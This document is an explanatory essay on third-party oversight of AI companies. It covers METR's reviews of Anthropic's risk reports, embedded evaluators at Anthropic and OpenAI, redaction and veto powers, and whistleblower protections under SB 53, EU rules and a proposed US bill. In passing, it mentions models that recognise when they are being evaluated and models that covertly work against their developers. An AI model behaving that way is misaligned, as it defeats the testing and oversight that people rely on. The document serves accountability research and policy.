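A reader who learned only that METR agreed with "low" would miss most of this. Limited ability will stop being reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic releases a new one every few months. METR accepted the finding but doubted the inference. An Anthropic employee may well hold the same view, but the review isn't evidence of that. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal report.

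Anthropic also included its own model Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it cannot supply facts the company left out, and Claude is more closely connected to the subject than any outside evaluator.

METR had much more access for two documents that it published on November 5. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. It also said that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An investigator should record these judgments separately, because a model can cross a warning threshold well before it is likely to cause a disaster.

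In the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of what it had seen allowed several interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

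### What reviewers may publish

The four METR reviews below gave Anthropic different powers over the text.

| Review | What METR examined | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one interview | Publication review under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report, extra documents and correspondence | Redaction and a general veto | Redacted nothing and allowed publication |
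| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report | Redaction and a veto | Redacted nothing, but suggested minor changes |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | A private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of nonpublic information | Removed most of the key evidence |

In 2025, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would use its publication review to prevent leaks, not to control conclusions about risk. The veto in May 2026 was more worrying on paper, but Anthropic let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

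A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose reviewers write 100 reports, of which 80 support the company's conclusion, and companies block 15 of the 20 that do not. Readers then see 85 reports, 94% of them favorable, when the true share is 80%. Giving reviewers the right to announce that a company has blocked a report would mostly solve this. METR's reviews of Anthropic show no sign of such blocking.

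METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a broader project covering several companies, which had no right to approve the published text. METR still cautioned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without the public finding out, and METR held back some unflattering claims.

Nondisclosure agreements can also keep an employee's doubts from becoming public after the employee shares them with an outside reviewer. If an employee tells a reviewer about a faulty grader and the agreement covers that information, the reviewer learns of the problem but the system card stays the same. Before an interview, the reviewer should tell the employee which parts of the conversation could be published.

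### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun work under this arrangement, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. They received company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis, but it can still remove much of the supporting evidence, as the November redactions show.

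Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approved of the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

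- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce will spend its six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

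"Employee-level" access is a loose standard, because employees cannot see everything at their company either. Still, an employee who becomes suspicious of a different training run can at least ask a colleague about it, while METR can access only one run in the first phase. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the original promise, because it starts from the access that an existing internal team has. OpenAI's agreements instead cover a defined set of projects. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considered plausible, but it did not mention Altman's pledge in the announcement. Mowshowitz also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

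One of Apollo's terms restricts how it can report employees' private doubts. It cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

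In the invented example where a grader passes 60 harmful replies, this rule would do little damage. The engineer could tell Apollo about the grader, and Apollo could reread a sample of replies and publish what it found. A red-teamer whose boss had hinted that the attacks should fail would be in a worse position. Testing the model can't establish what a manager said, so publication would depend on OpenAI's attestation, and asking for one might reveal who had talked. The evaluator could instead repeat the exercise with attackers who haven't been told to hold back.

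### The case for working inside the company

Outside evaluators have traditionally tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, sometimes for less than a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behavior, which testers cannot see by prompting a model. Models may also recognize when they are being evaluated.

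An embedded evaluator could help with several of the faults described in earlier sections. The evaluator could check whether engineers had trained on the six failures before reporting "0 failures in 1,000 tests", which saved copy of a model produced each score, and how well the red team had done on a model known to be dangerous. Over four months, staff also get to know the evaluators and may mention things in conversation that they would never put in a report.

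GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies start continuous assessments now and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It recommends that both cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends clear ways to escalate findings. A four-month pilot with two reports meets the quarterly minimum while it lasts, but does not provide the continuous assessment the paper recommends.

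### Access, evidence and testable claims

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about all these arrangements. A reviewer who may read all 2,000 replies behind a refusal rate knows nothing more about the rate until they read some. A company could truthfully announce that outsiders had "full access" to an evaluation that none of them had time to check. Readers should ask what the reviewer did with the access and what result would have changed their mind.

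Outside reviewers may also have little to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the discussion, and everyone could see whether an evaluator had done a good job.

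Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts more emphasis on checking claims. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will assess four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion." This is more specific than "the risk is low", but OpenAI and Apollo still have to agree on what would count as an incentive. For the invented refusal rate, a testable claim might be "In 1,000 new harmful requests from real users, independent graders will count at least 980 refusals." An employee who expected 920 would immediately know that they disagreed with it.

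The two approaches conflict over secrecy. Apollo Research has argued that a third party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. Cotra would reply that outsiders then can't tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. The better choice depends on the claim. If an evaluator reports that 16 of 500 replies were faulty, readers need to know how the evaluator drew the sample and defined "faulty", but they probably don't need to see the replies. A judgment such as "the risk is low" combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and METR's November assessment shows how little readers can check when most of those pieces are missing.

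### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

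Gyges also questioned METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI laboratories for its services but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding included $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation that had received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspected an understanding that the money would reach METR but conceded that this could not be proved.

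The other objections were practical. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. And bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could dismiss METR.

Gyges wrote on September 16, about a month before METR published its review, which included the criticism "far from adequate." That criticism makes it harder to believe that friendly evaluators will only offer praise. But METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and nobody knows whether a reviewer without such ties would have. One way to find out is to give a second team the same material without showing it METR's answer. If the two teams repeatedly disagreed in the same direction, Gyges's concern would look much stronger.

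The strength of the staffing objection depends on the task. Six people cannot watch everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do, but they can easily reread a sample of 500 replies. A small team can therefore check selected metrics well, as long as the team selects them and the company does not know in advance which ones it will check.

METR cannot stop a release, however independent it is. The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that do not exist, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. The second claim is hard to test, since evaluations may also give lawmakers the evidence they need to regulate.

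### What companies do with outside findings

The best figures on this come from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and independent organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings they identified, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

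Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a new safeguard, an access restriction or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

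Companies may have addressed some of the serious findings counted in the 86%. A company may fix a flaw quietly because it sees no benefit in crediting the evaluator or because a description would help attackers. It may also have found the flaw before the evaluator did. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from neglect, and neither can an employee at the evaluation organization who wonders whether the work made a difference. A written reply to each finding, as in the dissent record, would help. The Belfer researchers suggest formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modeled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transportation.

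Someone other than the managers responsible for a launch should also be able to order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the August 2026 risk report. The Trust had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report, although METR reviewed parts of it.

### California's SB 53

An employee whose company will not act on a doubt may want to take it to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

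SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. An evaluator who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons would probably qualify, but an engineer who maintains a general refusal grader might not. The protection also leaves out contractors, who do much of the red teaming.

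These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report.

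Publishing a misleading metric can violate SB 53, which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement can still violate it.

Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help design a pathogen, and an evaluator knows the test used a broken tool. If nobody else knows, the company may fall within the exception. Once the evaluator has explained the fault in writing to the person responsible for the claim, the company will find it much harder to call the statement reasonable. A dated internal dissent is therefore useful evidence even if managers ignore it. The 99% refusal rate would be a weaker case, because most requests behind such a figure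 have nothing to do with catastrophes.

Some employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects employees in any job who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The engineer with the grader could use it to report a suspected breach of SB 53, but it does not protect disagreement with a company's scientific judgment.

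### European Union rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers far more people than SB 53, including employees, former employees, job applicants, trainees, shareholders, people who work for a company's suppliers, and self-employed contractors, potentially including freelance red-teamers.

Practitioners may report through the company's internal channel or directly to a competent authority. For general-purpose models, this includes the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public only in narrower circumstances, such as when an authority has not taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that the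 information was true at the time, and they stay protected if they made an honest mistake. An employer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights.

An honest but misleading metric is more likely to qualify here than in California. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. A company that sincerely trusts a badly designed test may breach that duty, and the Commission can fine it for negligent as well as intentional breaches. The directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules as breaches, even if they are technically lawful. However, a score that appears only in a blog post and is not part of the evaluations the AI Act requires may fall outside both laws.

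Legal protection depends partly on where an engineer works. EU countries apply the directive through their own employment and whistleblowing laws, which an engineer in Dublin or Paris can use against a local employer. An engineer in San Francisco can send information to the AI Office but may be unable to enforce European protection against dismissal by a Californian company.

### Federal proposals in the United States

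Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The legislation, which remains a proposal, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. The bill would protect reports of security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and of violations of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department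 of Labor and later sue. Employees could not sign these rights away.

The bill has no category for misleading metrics, but some of them might qualify indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, even if the company made it honestly. If a company used the faulty 99% figure to advertise its chatbot, an employee might reasonably suspect a violation of federal law. That would be harder to argue if the figure appeared in a technical appendix instead.

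Existing federal law helps mainly where investors are involved. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Fraud generally requires more than an honest mistake, but employees need only a reasonable belief that it occurred to be protected. Frances Haugen's lawyers used securities law when they complained to the commission that Facebook had misled investors.

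The table applies the three sets of rules to invented cases. The entries are readings of the legal texts, and a court could disagree.

| What the employee knows | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers knew a biology test was broken but published "low risk" | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
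| Managers sincerely trusted the same test after a reasonable check | Weak case for a violation | Protected if the employee reasonably believes the test fell below required standards | Uncertain without a specific danger |
| A chatbot's general refusal rate is 96%, but the company reports 99% | Probably not protected | Possible if the score is part of a required evaluation | Possible if the company advertises the score to consumers |

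### Talking to an evaluator

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who reports a doubt only to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but does not list nonprofit evaluators. The federal bill has a similar gap. The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel, but an evaluator does not gain that role just by working in the company's offices.

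Companies could close the gap in their contracts with embedded evaluators. A contract could allow any employee or contractor to report doubts about a safety metric to the evaluators, and commit the company not to punish anyone for doing so. It would also need to specify what evaluators may publish from those conversations. The dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for the way he communicated with METR shows why staff would want that protection in writing.

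Until such agreements exist, an employee who talks to an evaluator should also report the doubt in writing to a recipient covered by whistleblower law, ideally after consulting a lawyer who does not work for the company. The report should identify the figure, the suspected fault, the test that would confirm it, and the harm that relying on the figure could cause. For example, "The tool failed in 40 of 50 runs, and we reported those runs as evidence that the model lacks the ability" identifies a record the regulator can demand, while "I don't trust our biology results" gives the regulator almost nothing to investigate.
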